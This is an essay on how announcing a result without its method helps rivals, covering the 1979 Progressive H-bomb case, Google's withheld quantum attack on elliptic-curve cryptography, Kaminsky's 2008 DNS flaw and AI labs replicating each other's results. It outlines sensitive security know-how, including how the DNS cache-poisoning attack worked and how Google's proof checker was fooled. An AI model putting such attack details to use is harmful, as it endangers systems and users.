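In February 1979 one of the magazine's editors, Samuel Day, sent the drawings to Rathjens, who sent them to Washington. Federal judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979), records what happened next. On February 27 the Department of Energy received the article with a letter from Day asking it to verify the technical accuracy. The department's lawyer telephoned on March 1 to say that the article contained Restricted Data. The next day Duane Sewell, who was in charge of defense programs, met the magazine's staff and offered to help rewrite the secret parts so that the rest could be published.

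The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8. Warren issued a temporary order against publication the following day and heard the case on March 26.

Bethe swore in an affidavit for the government that the article, despite a number of technical errors, correctly described the essential design and operation of hydrogen bombs. He found no such description in the public literature, and didn't believe that scientists outside the government weapons programs knew the concepts. His testimony fits what he had written in 1952, that the design came about through a series of accidents. If so, a reader of encyclopedias shouldn't have been able to work it out by reasoning alone.

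That May, the magazine printed extracts from both sides' affidavits in *The United States vs. The Progressive*. A government witness pointed out that countries had taken two to nine years to get from a fission explosion to a hydrogen bomb, and argued that the article would shorten that time. A defense physicist swore that any competent physicist who saw the drawing in Teller's encyclopedia article could reach the same ideas, "not within years, but within hours". Another said that the secret had been a major discovery in 1950 but wasn't one in 1979. Several defense witnesses worked at government laboratories.

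The defense also had a good reply to Bethe, which was that people who work with classified literature every day may be poor judges of what outsiders can deduce without it. But anyone who calls an answer obvious after seeing it has the same problem. A physicist who has read Morland's article knows which parts of the encyclopedia drawing to take seriously. Five of the defense's physicists avoided this problem because they weren't legally free to read the article, but this also kept them from comparing their deductions with it.

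Neither side tried the obvious experiment of giving some capable physicists the public sources and a few months, as Livermore had done for the fission bomb. Rathjens's students failed, but they were studying political science, and Morland had help when he succeeded. Morrison's figure of a year for a first-rate physicist was an untested estimate. The evidence suggests that an outsider could find the concept, but gives little reason to think it would take only hours.

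### Blind alleys in court

Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, since it could provide "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He didn't think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb also takes a large, sophisticated industry and resourceful scientists. As an example of a blind alley, he cited French physicists who left an elementary feature of the chain reaction out of an equation in the late 1930s. No nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Once a country has the basic concepts, he wrote, the rest "may easily follow".

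The history of the hydrogen bomb supports him on this point more strongly than he could have known, because the Soviet and Chinese records were still closed. The United States and the Soviet Union each spent years on a design that couldn't work, and each tested a two-stage bomb about 20 months after finding the concept. By the dates above, China found the concept about one year after its first fission test, and France about seven years after its own. Morland's article might therefore have saved China roughly one year at most, and France roughly seven.

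But "easily" is too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with what Warren said about industry. The 20-month figure applies to countries that already had fission bombs, test sites and thousands of weapons workers. A country without a fission bomb would have saved no time until it had built one.

Warren's other main argument was that the information must be hard to obtain, because only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first test. But by 1979 only six countries had openly tested a nuclear explosive of any kind. Five of them had hydrogen bombs, and the sixth, India, had held its first nuclear test only five years before. Every country that had tried hard and long enough had succeeded. Most of the rest hadn't tried, so their not having the bomb isn't evidence that the concept was hard to find.

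He also relied on what he called a disparity of risk. If he wrongly stopped the magazine from publishing, he would infringe its freedom of speech, which could be corrected later. If he wrongly let it publish, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This reasoning needs some estimate of how much the article would raise the chance of annihilation. Without one, it would justify suppressing almost anything about nuclear weapons, including the news in 1952 that the hydrogen bomb existed.

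The world had known for a generation that hydrogen bombs worked, and the government wasn't asking Warren to suppress that fact. In the terms used here, the case was about disclosing a concept, with a little of the method. Warren's phrase about blind alleys applies well to disclosing a concept but poorly to disclosing that a bomb exists. After Mike, the Soviet government knew that a hydrogen bomb existed and still went further down a blind alley.

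Warren proposed that five mediators try to settle the dispute out of court. The two sides didn't agree to this, and he issued the injunction.

### The secret comes out anyway

The injunction didn't stop other people from looking. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a secret 1956 weapons report on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library and mailed copies to newspapers. The government argued that readers would need Morland's article to make sense of the report. Morland mocks this as a lawyer's trick, though it may well have been true. Clues aren't much use to someone who can't tell which ones matter, as the Soviet physicists showed when they set Fuchs's plans aside.

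Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn to identify published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. In August Charles Hansen, a private citizen, circulated a letter to Senator Charles Percy that set out his own guesses. It contained obvious errors but vaguely described the central idea. One newspaper published it in September, and others threatened to.

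The government then dropped the case as moot. An appeals court vacated the injunction, so no higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning. *The Progressive* published the article unaltered in its November issue, six months later than planned.

### Confirmation by censorship

Day had asked the Department of Energy to check whether the article was accurate. The department more or less confirmed that it was by replying that it contained Restricted Data. Incorrect ideas about bomb design might technically count as Restricted Data too, but governments don't usually go to court to suppress them.

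How much a lawsuit tells a reader depends on how often the government would sue over a mistaken article. Suppose a foreign physicist hears Morland's idea and gives it a 20 percent chance of being right. She thinks the government would sue over a correct article 90 percent of the time and over a mistaken one 5 percent of the time. After the suit, she should put the chance at

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 ÷ 0.22

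or about 82 percent. The suit has turned a freelance writer's guess into something worth a research program.

The real confirmation was stronger than this. Bethe, a leading expert on the subject, had sworn in a public affidavit that the article was essentially correct. The government asked the court to remove only certain passages, and the defense said that the basic secret took up eleven lines in the first two. Warren's published findings went further and stated that various public sources suggested possible designs, but that none correctly described the type used in American weapons. A reader could therefore learn from a court document that every earlier published design was wrong, and then see in the article, when it came out in November, which design the government had considered right.

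The suit also helped Morland correct his article. Lawyers for the two sides had argued in secret filings over how to define the three concepts at stake, and Morland read censored versions after the case ended. From them and from other leaks that year, he learned that several of his explanations were mistaken, which he might not have discovered if the government hadn't sued. He published a page of corrections one month after the article.

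This history is relevant to revealing that a result exists, even though the bomb's existence was already known, because "there is a hydrogen bomb" and "this description of it is correct" are both yes-or-no facts that contain no physics. Knowing the first did little for the Soviet team in 1952, but knowing the second helped the French a great deal in 1967, if Billaud's story is right, because Carayol had already given them a description to confirm. A bare yes is most useful to someone who already has a good guess. A team that plans to say only that a result exists therefore needs to know what guesses are already circulating, and telling a rival whether a particular guess is right isn't harmless.

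### Why officials refuse to comment

The usual defense against this is to refuse to comment on any guess, right or wrong. Under Department of Energy rules, people with access to Restricted Data may not confirm or expand on the accuracy or classification of such information when it appears in public. An official who confirms that a page in an encyclopedia is classified shows the reader which page to study, so the rule has a purpose even when the information is in every library and the rule can seem absurd.

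Officials have to apply the rule to false articles as well. In the example above, a government that sues over most correct articles also reveals something when it doesn't sue. The physicist's estimate would fall from 20 percent to under 3 percent, and she would know to look elsewhere. If the government never reacts to anything, her estimate stays at 20 percent whichever article she reads. If an agency denies false stories and declines to discuss true ones, any reporter who asks often enough can learn that a refusal to comment means the story is true.

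Officials who stay silent can't correct a frightening mistake, and they can't ask an editor to remove a dangerous paragraph, because the request would reveal that it is dangerous. Sewell's offer to help rewrite the article was courteous and probably sincere, but it would have confirmed the secret to the magazine's staff even if they had accepted. By suing, the government confirmed Morland's idea to the whole world and delayed the article by about six months, though it couldn't have known in March that the delay would be so short. If the injunction had held for ten years, and if few rivals had known what was in the article, suing might have been the better choice.

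If the government had kept quiet, the article would have appeared in May with only the magazine vouching for it. Foreign weapons scientists would presumably have read it, and some might have seen that it made sense. Others might have taken it, like the two encyclopedia drawings, for a guess by someone who had never seen a bomb.

### Did the article spread the bomb?

No public evidence links Morland's article to any country's weapons program. In 1998, 19 years after the article came out, India announced that it had tested a hydrogen bomb, but many outside experts doubt that the bomb worked as intended. North Korea first made the same claim in 2016, and its much larger test in 2017 made the claim more believable. Both countries had spent decades working on nuclear technology and had to develop a fission bomb first.

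These dates suggest that the concept alone didn't bring the rush of new hydrogen bombs the government had feared. But they have the same weakness as Warren's count of five countries, since most governments weren't trying to build one. The article may have saved India or North Korea from pursuing a design that wouldn't work, and neither country may ever disclose it.

No one could now separate the effect of the article from that of everything published since. Magazines, newspapers and campaign groups have printed their own illustrated explanations. The Department of Energy released its one-sentence description ten months after *The Progressive* published, so a country that wanted only the basic concept could get it from an official source.

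## Announcing a result while withholding the method

A country can prove that it has a hydrogen bomb by exploding one, but the fallout carries clues to the design. In March 2026, Google's quantum computing researchers tried to prove a dangerous result without leaving such clues. They had found a way for a quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies and much internet traffic, using far fewer computing resources than before. They withheld the method but published the resources it needs and a cryptographic proof that it works.

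In this kind of cryptography, each user has a secret number and a public key computed from it. Working backwards from the key to the secret would take ordinary computers too long to be practical. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could do it. Nobody has built one that large, so researchers estimate how large it would have to be. They count logical qubits, the machine's error-corrected working memory, and Toffoli gates, the resource-intensive operations that largely determine how long it runs.

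Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, announced a quantum attack that needs 70 to 90 million gates. The best earlier attack with a practical number of gates needed about 200 million, and roughly twice as many qubits. In the blog post *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, two of the team's leaders, Babbush and Neven (2026), explained why the team withheld the method. They wrote that owners of vulnerable systems need to know how close the danger is, but attackers shouldn't be shown how to carry out the attack. The team also wanted outsiders to be able to check the claim, because an unsupported one could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies.

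### What Google proved

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about why. For example, someone could prove that a program added two secret numbers and got 5, without revealing whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Google's proof worked as follows:

1. Google wrote a program that reads a circuit, which is a list of quantum operations, and simulates it on an ordinary computer.
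2. The program uses the circuit's own data to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs. Any change to the circuit changes the tests, so Google couldn't simply choose easy ones.
3. The program checks the circuit's answer for every input and counts its qubits and gates.
4. A proof system certifies that the program ran successfully on some secret circuit within the stated limits. Anyone can check the certificate without seeing the circuit.

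If a circuit were wrong on more than 1 percent of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99^9024, or less than 1 in 2^130. Shor's method can tolerate a small share of errors, so Google didn't need to prove that the circuit was always right.

The proof covers only point addition, a calculation the attack repeats 28 times. Google published upper limits for two versions of this calculation and for the whole attack.

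| | Version with fewer qubits | Version with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| One point addition (proved) | 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million gates | 1,425 qubits, 2.1 million gates |
| Whole attack (calculated) | 1,200 qubits, 90 million gates | 1,450 qubits, 70 million gates |

The second row follows from the first by a standard calculation. Each point addition also needs table lookups that use 3 × 2^16 gates, or about 0.2 million. The version with fewer qubits therefore takes about (2.7 + 0.2) × 28, or 81 million gates, which is within the published limit of 90 million.

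Google also estimated that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and take about nine minutes if the attacker had done half the work in advance. The proof doesn't cover these figures, which depend on assumptions about future hardware.

Google disclosed that the result existed and published performance figures, but Babbush and colleagues kept the new concept secret. They acknowledged that their proof also revealed two features of the circuit, though they pointed out that recent published attacks shared both.

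### A forged proof

Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof that appeared to beat Google's, and Google's checking software accepted it. The proof certified a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which would have been a major advance.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes flaws the company found in Google's program. One let a circuit use operations with invalid code numbers, which the program carried out but didn't count. The circuit actually used about 6 million Toffoli gates. Another let the circuit erase data in a way that a quantum computer can't.

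Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But for two weeks, a stranger with a forged proof could have looked as convincing as Google, which showed that trusting such a proof means trusting the software behind it.

Trail of Bits also considered what Google's figures implied about the secret circuit. The hardest part of point addition is a kind of division. A simple design needs room for four 256-bit numbers, and a common way of making the calculation reversible takes 512 more qubits. That makes 1,536 qubits, well above Google's 1,175, so Google must have found a way around this requirement. A rival couldn't tell from the figures how Google did this, but could tell which designs to rule out and which problem to work on.

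### Two months to a matching circuit

About two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published a full design in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). He reported that it needs about 1.5 percent more qubits than Google's and between 6.5 and 10 percent fewer Toffoli gates. He also released his code.

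He took the main idea from an earlier paper by Tanuj Khattar, Craig Gidney and others. Khattar and Gidney also co-wrote Google's announcement. Euclid's algorithm can do the division by repeatedly shrinking a pair of numbers. Older circuits updated a second pair at the same time and needed memory for both. The idea is to work through the first pair, record each decision, and then replay the decisions on the second pair.

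Schrottenloher took the outline of the attack from Google's paper and older work, and added his own shortcuts for the arithmetic. Like Clifford Cocks at GCHQ, he was unusually well prepared for the problem when he heard about it. He had already helped to design an attack on elliptic curves with a record low number of qubits, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026).

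Ivezic dates the earlier paper to October 2025, about five months before Google's announcement. Nobody published this use of it in those five months, and Schrottenloher did two months after the announcement. The timing suggests that the news helped, though we don't know when Schrottenloher started. The news cut the time by half if the same design would otherwise have taken four months from the announcement, and by 83 percent if it would have taken a year.

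Schrottenloher's paper is openly a response to Google's. He compares his circuits with Google's figures and says he wants to make the result fully reproducible. But he credits the main idea to the earlier paper, which Google's researchers had published themselves.

### Why one secret needed others

Gidney had found the improvement about a year before Schrottenloher's paper and wanted to publish it. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he recalls meeting resistance to publishing such work for the first time. He thought a quantum computer able to break this cryptography was unlikely within a few years but gave it more than a 10 percent chance. Some companies might not replace their systems in time. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise, and he liked the idea of publishing one.

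He didn't expect the secret to last the year. He wrote that secrets are "contagious", because keeping one means keeping another. Quantum circuits for very different purposes share parts such as adders and multipliers. In a paper about another algorithm, his team had already described a way to multiply with less memory, and any reader could apply it to elliptic curves. To keep the attack secret, Google would have had to hold back useful work unrelated to code-breaking.

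Gidney now thinks that researchers should publish openly. He gives three reasons for expecting similar secrets to fail:

- Announcing a secret attracts people to the problem. Quantum computing is such a small field that wide publicity could multiply the number working on a problem by a hundred.
- Knowing that a solution exists is sometimes enough to find one. He cites George Dantzig, a student who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.
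- The announcement tells criminals and governments whom to threaten for the method.

Gidney designed the secret circuits, so his judgment that Schrottenloher used the same key ideas is strong evidence. His view that secrecy wasn't worthwhile deserves a little more caution, because he had wanted to publish from the start.

The Dantzig story is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody had told him that the problems had solutions, and he assumed that they did. The story shows that confidence can help, but not how often, because we don't hear about students who mistake an unsolvable problem for homework.

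### Whether AI helped

Google had released its checking program along with the proof. On May 30, two days before Schrottenloher's paper appeared, the company Eigen Labs used the program to start a public contest to improve point-addition circuits, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). Many contestants used AI agents. They could run the program once to learn whether a new circuit worked and what resources it needed. In the *Progressive* case, a guesser had needed the government's reaction to learn whether a guess was right.

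*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports no sign in the contest's record that an AI agent had independently applied the key idea, record-and-replay, to elliptic curves before Schrottenloher published. Contestants started using it only after his paper came out. This is weak evidence about what AI could do, because the contest was only days old and few people had joined.

Progress was fast once the method was public. On June 2 Justin Drake, a co-author of Google's paper, posted that contestants had beaten the paper's circuit by 8.4 percent, according to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization*. The contest scored each circuit by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of gates. By July 26 more than a hundred people and their agents had cut the score from 10.75 billion to 1.5 billion, half of Google's 3 billion.

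The contest set a slightly easier task than Google's. A version adapted to Google's task scored about 2 billion, still roughly a third lower than Google's score. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* that the contest can't show how much of the improvement was due to AI. People chose which directions to pursue, and many attempts stayed private.

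According to the available evidence, a human specialist reproduced the result, and people working with AI agents made most of the later improvement. The agents' late start also suggests that the concept helped them a lot, even though they already had news of the result, the figures and a way to check their answers.

### Thirteen days in 2008

In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. On July 8 he and several software makers announced the flaw and released patches. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he explained it at a conference in August, but the details stayed secret for less than two weeks.

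On July 21 Thomas Dullien, who blogged as Halvar Flake, posted a guess that was essentially right. The security company Matasano, whose staff knew the details, then published an explanation by mistake. It quickly took the page down, but copies had already spread, and working attack software was public within days.

The flaw let an attacker send users to a false address. When a server asks for the address of a website, an attacker can send a forged reply, but it has to contain the right one of 65,536 possible identification numbers. If the attacker can send 100 forged replies before the real one arrives, each attempt has a 100 in 65,536 chance of success, so the attack takes about 655 attempts on average. Servers remember a real answer, often for a day, and the attacker has to wait that long before trying again. At one attempt a day, the attack would take almost two years. Kaminsky's method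 avoided the wait by asking about a new, nonexistent name each time, such as a1.example.com and then a2.example.com, and including a false address for the real site in the forged replies. At ten attempts a second, the attack would take about a minute.

Experts already knew that attackers could forge replies. The patches made forgery harder by also randomizing the port, a second number the attacker had to guess. Anyone who looked at the patches could see that the secret attack involved forged replies, so Dullien had far less to work out than someone who had heard only that the internet had a serious flaw.

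Some experts also suspected that Kaminsky was exaggerating an old problem, so he privately told a few of them how the attack worked, and they vouched for him. One of those he told worked at Matasano. A zero-knowledge proof might have convinced the doubters without giving anyone a secret to leak, although the patches would still have been a clue.

The 13 days helped because operators could install the patches in that time. Google's two months helped defenders less, because replacing cryptography takes years, and hardly hindered attackers, because nobody yet has a quantum computer that could run the circuits.

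### The DeepMind findings

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced another result about breaking cryptography. Its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found more efficient attacks on RSA. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that one attack forges signatures and the other factors keys. Both target old 1024-bit keys; longer keys remain secure. According to Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, the published figures include four billion queries for a single forgery and a 3.5-fold cut in computing costs.

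There is no clear evidence that DeepMind withheld the methods or that outsiders later rebuilt them. This case therefore can't be counted as a second test of Google's approach, and it doesn't help show how long such a secret lasts.

### When the claim is false

On March 24, 1951, President Juan Perón announced that Argentina had achieved controlled nuclear fusion. The physicist Ronald Richter had supposedly done it in a laboratory on an island in Patagonia. Perón didn't say how, and scientists who inspected the work the following year found no evidence of fusion.

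Lyman Spitzer, an astrophysicist at Princeton, doubted the claim, but it made him think about how to hold a gas hot enough for fusion. He devised the stellarator, which confines the gas with magnetic fields, and that summer the US Atomic Energy Commission funded his study of it.

Richter's claim helped Spitzer by drawing his attention to a problem that his work on hot gases in space had prepared him for. It can't have given him a working method, because Richter had none, and it can't have helped by convincing him that Richter had succeeded. Galileo had described the same effect on his attention when he said that news of the telescope gave him the will to apply his mind.

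A false announcement can start a real research program, but researchers still have to do the work, which for fusion took 70 years. No controlled fusion experiment released more energy than it delivered to its target until 2022, and the one that did used lasers instead of magnetic fields.

### Rumors without figures

People may believe the wrong thing when an announcement contains too little information. In November 2026, rumors spread for two weeks that an AI company had broken an important kind of encryption. Many people assumed the encryption was RSA. Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was examining claims that someone had broken 2048-bit RSA, the version in wide use (Tangermann 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*).

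On November 30 Anthropic published the work, which didn't concern RSA. One of its four papers described a new quantum attack on the standards meant to replace RSA and elliptic curves. The attack would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). Including that figure in the original announcement would have prevented much of the alarm.

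Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of findings that affected "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they didn't name an algorithm. *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) reports that social media users again claimed an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA. An attacker who believed them might waste effort on the wrong target, much as Soviet physicists worked harder on the Layer Cake after the Mike test, but defenders could waste effort too.

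### What proof, figures and reputation add

Google's reputation made its claim more believable even to people who disliked the secrecy. Two days after the announcement, Simon (2026) wrote to a cryptography mailing list, in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, that he usually doubted attacks whose details were withheld. But he noted the well-known names on the paper, and that Google had apparently brought forward its own plans to replace vulnerable cryptography. Another member found the figures unsurprising because they resembled published estimates for RSA.

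A proof matters more when the announcer is unknown. Suppose a rival thinks a claim is 90 percent likely to be true if it comes from a famous laboratory and 10 percent likely if it comes from a stranger. A sound proof raises both to 99 percent. If the rival needs to be at least 50 percent confident to start work, the proof changes the rival's decision only in the stranger's case.

Rivals who see a well-known name also know whose earlier papers to read, and in Google's case those papers led to the main idea. An anonymous announcement with the same proof would have given less away. But after the forgery, readers would have had good reason to doubt an anonymous proof until experts had examined the software.

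The figures probably helped rivals more than the proof did, because they set a target and ruled out designs that used too much memory. They were also what defenders most needed, so leaving them out would have defeated much of the purpose of Google's announcement.

The proof didn't remove the demand for an open method. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* advised the company's clients to build new systems with quantum-resistant cryptography, but also called on independent teams to reproduce Google's estimates. The company objected to planning a worldwide change around a claim that only one team could fully examine, so withholding the method gave honest researchers another reason to rebuild it.

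Google's announcement gave rivals the proof, the figures and the company's name on the same day, so we can't separate their effects by looking at what happened afterwards. A laboratory with an unpublished result could separate them with an experiment. It would recruit similar teams under confidentiality agreements and give one group only the problem. Eight other groups would also learn that a solution exists, and each would get a different combination of the figures, a proof and the laboratory's name, with one group getting none of them. The laboratory would measure how long each team took and record which approaches it tried first.

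Giving a team the problem would already direct its attention there, so a second experiment should let teams choose among several problems and test whether an announcement changes their choice. With five teams in each of the nine groups, the first experiment alone would need 45 teams. Fewer than that may be working on quantum attacks, so the laboratory would probably have to choose a result from a larger field.

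## How much existence news helps AI developers and AI-run research

How much a rival gains from learning that a result exists depends partly on how hard the remaining search is, and AI has made some kinds of search much easier. AI companies also often announce new abilities without revealing how they achieved them, so their rivals have had plenty of practice working out the methods themselves.

### From o1 to R1

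On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI didn't publish o1's training method and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. On January 20, 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores on many tests, and published a paper explaining how it worked.

OpenAI had revealed much more than o1's existence. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included performance figures, such as a place among the top 500 US students in a qualifying exam for the national math olympiad. It also outlined the concept, which was to use large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to improve the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. OpenAI added that o1 kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. The software developer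 Willison quotes this passage in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. A rival could infer from it that the approach was worth a lot of computing power.

According to its paper, DeepSeek started with its existing V3 base model and gave it mathematics and programming problems that a computer could mark. It rewarded correct answers and the use of a fixed layout, without first showing the model examples of good reasoning. The model's score on the 2024 edition of the same qualifying exam rose from 15.6 percent to 71 percent. This version tended to mix languages, so for R1 itself DeepSeek began with some worked examples and added further rounds of training.

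DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed. One scored each reasoning step separately, and the other used a tree search like those in game-playing programs. Outsiders trying to guess how o1 worked had taken both ideas seriously, and OpenAI's outline was too vague to rule out either.

The announcement halved DeepSeek's time only if the company would otherwise have needed until the end of May 2025. DeepSeek might have finished sooner than that, because it already had the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1, which it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1. Alibaba, Google and Moonshot also released reasoning models between late November 2024 and January 20, 2025. o1 may have prompted all of this work, or the whole field may already have been close.

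Rivals could also use o1, which complicates the comparison much as espionage does for the atomic bomb. Like Europeans who owned Chinese porcelain, they had access to the product, but they could also ask it questions. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later wrote in the journal *Nature* that it hadn't done so deliberately, although web pages in its base model's training data contained some answers from those models.

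### Copying what is known to work

On December 27, 2024, the day after DeepSeek released V3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "it is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works". He added that it is extremely hard to do something new and risky without knowing whether it will work.

This is close to Wiener's argument, and Altman had experience of going first. But he was also claiming credit for his side, as Galileo was when he made the opposite argument. Developers who "copy" a language model also usually have much more than the knowledge that it works. They have published papers, open-source software and former employees of the leading company, and they can often experiment with the model itself.

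The spread of models like GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, shows how these kinds of help combine. Ben Cottier, a researcher who studied this spread in 2022, found that lack of computing power held other developers back most, followed by a shortage of skilled people. The main things that sped them up included publicity about what GPT-3 could do, open-source tools for training large models, and sponsors who paid for computing. A comparable model, Meta's OPT-175B, still took two years to become available for download.

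Cottier's finding about publicity supports Wiener, since developers had reason to doubt that simply making a model bigger would be worthwhile. But OpenAI had published a long paper on GPT-3 that gave the model's size and architecture, and had withheld mainly the trained model. So Cottier's study mostly shows that a lack of money and skill stops rivals that already have much of the method.

More recent lags are shorter. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. In late 2025, it put the average lag between the best downloadable models and the best models overall at about three months. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #162*, thought the leading laboratories were so close that their parity needed explaining.

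We can't tell from a seven-month lag how much time the news saved, because we don't know how long the followers would have taken without it. Followers also get more than the news that a result exists, so short lags could come from published methods, shared suppliers or training on a leader's outputs.

### A rumor about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A $1 million Millennium Prize Problem asks whether the motion always stays smooth or can break down, with some tiny part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. By the summer of 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on the subject with help from AI models. They had a breakthrough on August 15.

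On September 1 OpenAI heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, it responded by setting an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. About 88 hours after the first agents started, they had proved that the motion of a fluid under the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. Putting the proof into a form a computer could check took another 17 hours. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that the effort used roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. Altman explained, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

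The rumor seems to have been wrong about Navier–Stokes. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster and Alpöge had resolved several closely related problems, but the proof of the breakdown came from OpenAI. So a claim that overstated what anyone had achieved set off a search, as Richter's claim about fusion had in 1951, though this time the search succeeded within a week.

OpenAI gave a second reason for starting, a sharp improvement in its internal model, so it might soon have tried these problems anyway. Suppose the rumor brought the start forward by w days. The work took 88 + 17 = 105 hours, or about 4.4 days, so the rumor removed this share of the time:

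w ÷ (w + 4.4)

If OpenAI would have started only 4.4 days later without the rumor, the rumor saved 50 percent of the total time. If it would have waited a month, the rumor saved 87 percent. When the search takes less than a week, even a one-week delay in starting makes up most of the total, so by this measure news that ends the delay gives most of the result away. But 87 percent of the time is only 30 days in this case, and someone who needs time to prepare cares about the number of days.

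The agents used about 300 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models produce) on all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The remaining 57 percent went to problems that the rumor hadn't ruled out. Willison estimated that the whole effort would have cost $15 million if the model had been priced like the weaker GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, Navier–Stokes alone would have cost $6.5 million, so a rumor that named the problem could have saved $8.5 million.

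OpenAI may have learned more than the fact that a result existed. Buckmaster told Scientific American that the company already had a team on the problem, and alleged that after hearing of his work it concentrated on "forcing", the often-ignored version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. If so, OpenAI had a useful part of the concept. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the company denied all the allegations about the proof's origins. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the two proofs differ significantly. It couldn't rule out that data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

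Both teams also relied heavily on a strategy from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. So OpenAI's agents didn't have to find every important idea themselves, and neither did Schrottenloher when he matched Google's secret circuits.

An earlier case went in the other direction. In 2026 OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. Alpöge then tried the problem on Anthropic's model Mythos. According to Zvi's *AI #170*, Mythos could also solve it, sometimes with OpenAI's argument and sometimes with a different one. OpenAI's proof was already public by then, so this wasn't a clean test of existence news. For conjectures in particular, news of a solution usually includes whether the conjecture was true, so a team that would have divided its effort equally between proving and disproving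 it can drop half of the work.

### Two proofs on one day

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about the limits of calculation. OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). The timing could suggest that this was another case like Navier–Stokes, with one company responding to news of the other's result.

The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern with many more terms. The determinant has a shortcut that keeps the work manageable as the table grows, and the conjecture implies that the permanent has no such shortcut.

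Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that in Anthropic's proof, the number of additions and multiplications needed for a table with n rows is at least about

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. Any fixed power of n, such as n^5, equals 2^(5 × log n) if the logarithm is to base 2. Because (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log n, the work eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, so it establishes a somewhat weaker limit.

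After a first look, Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the two proofs used similar techniques. Both compress the calculation and finish with diagonalization, an old method for constructing something that differs from every entry in a list. 张 reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. In a short Czech news item, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, miho (2026) calls them independent but offers no evidence.

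We can't tell from these accounts when OpenAI started or whether it had heard about Anthropic's work, so the two proofs don't count for or against Wiener. Release dates alone can't answer such questions, and researchers can also reach the same result because they use the same tools. *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* (Hall, 2026) describes how an MIT student and a pair of University of California cryptographers each got a proof by using the same OpenAI model in different ways.

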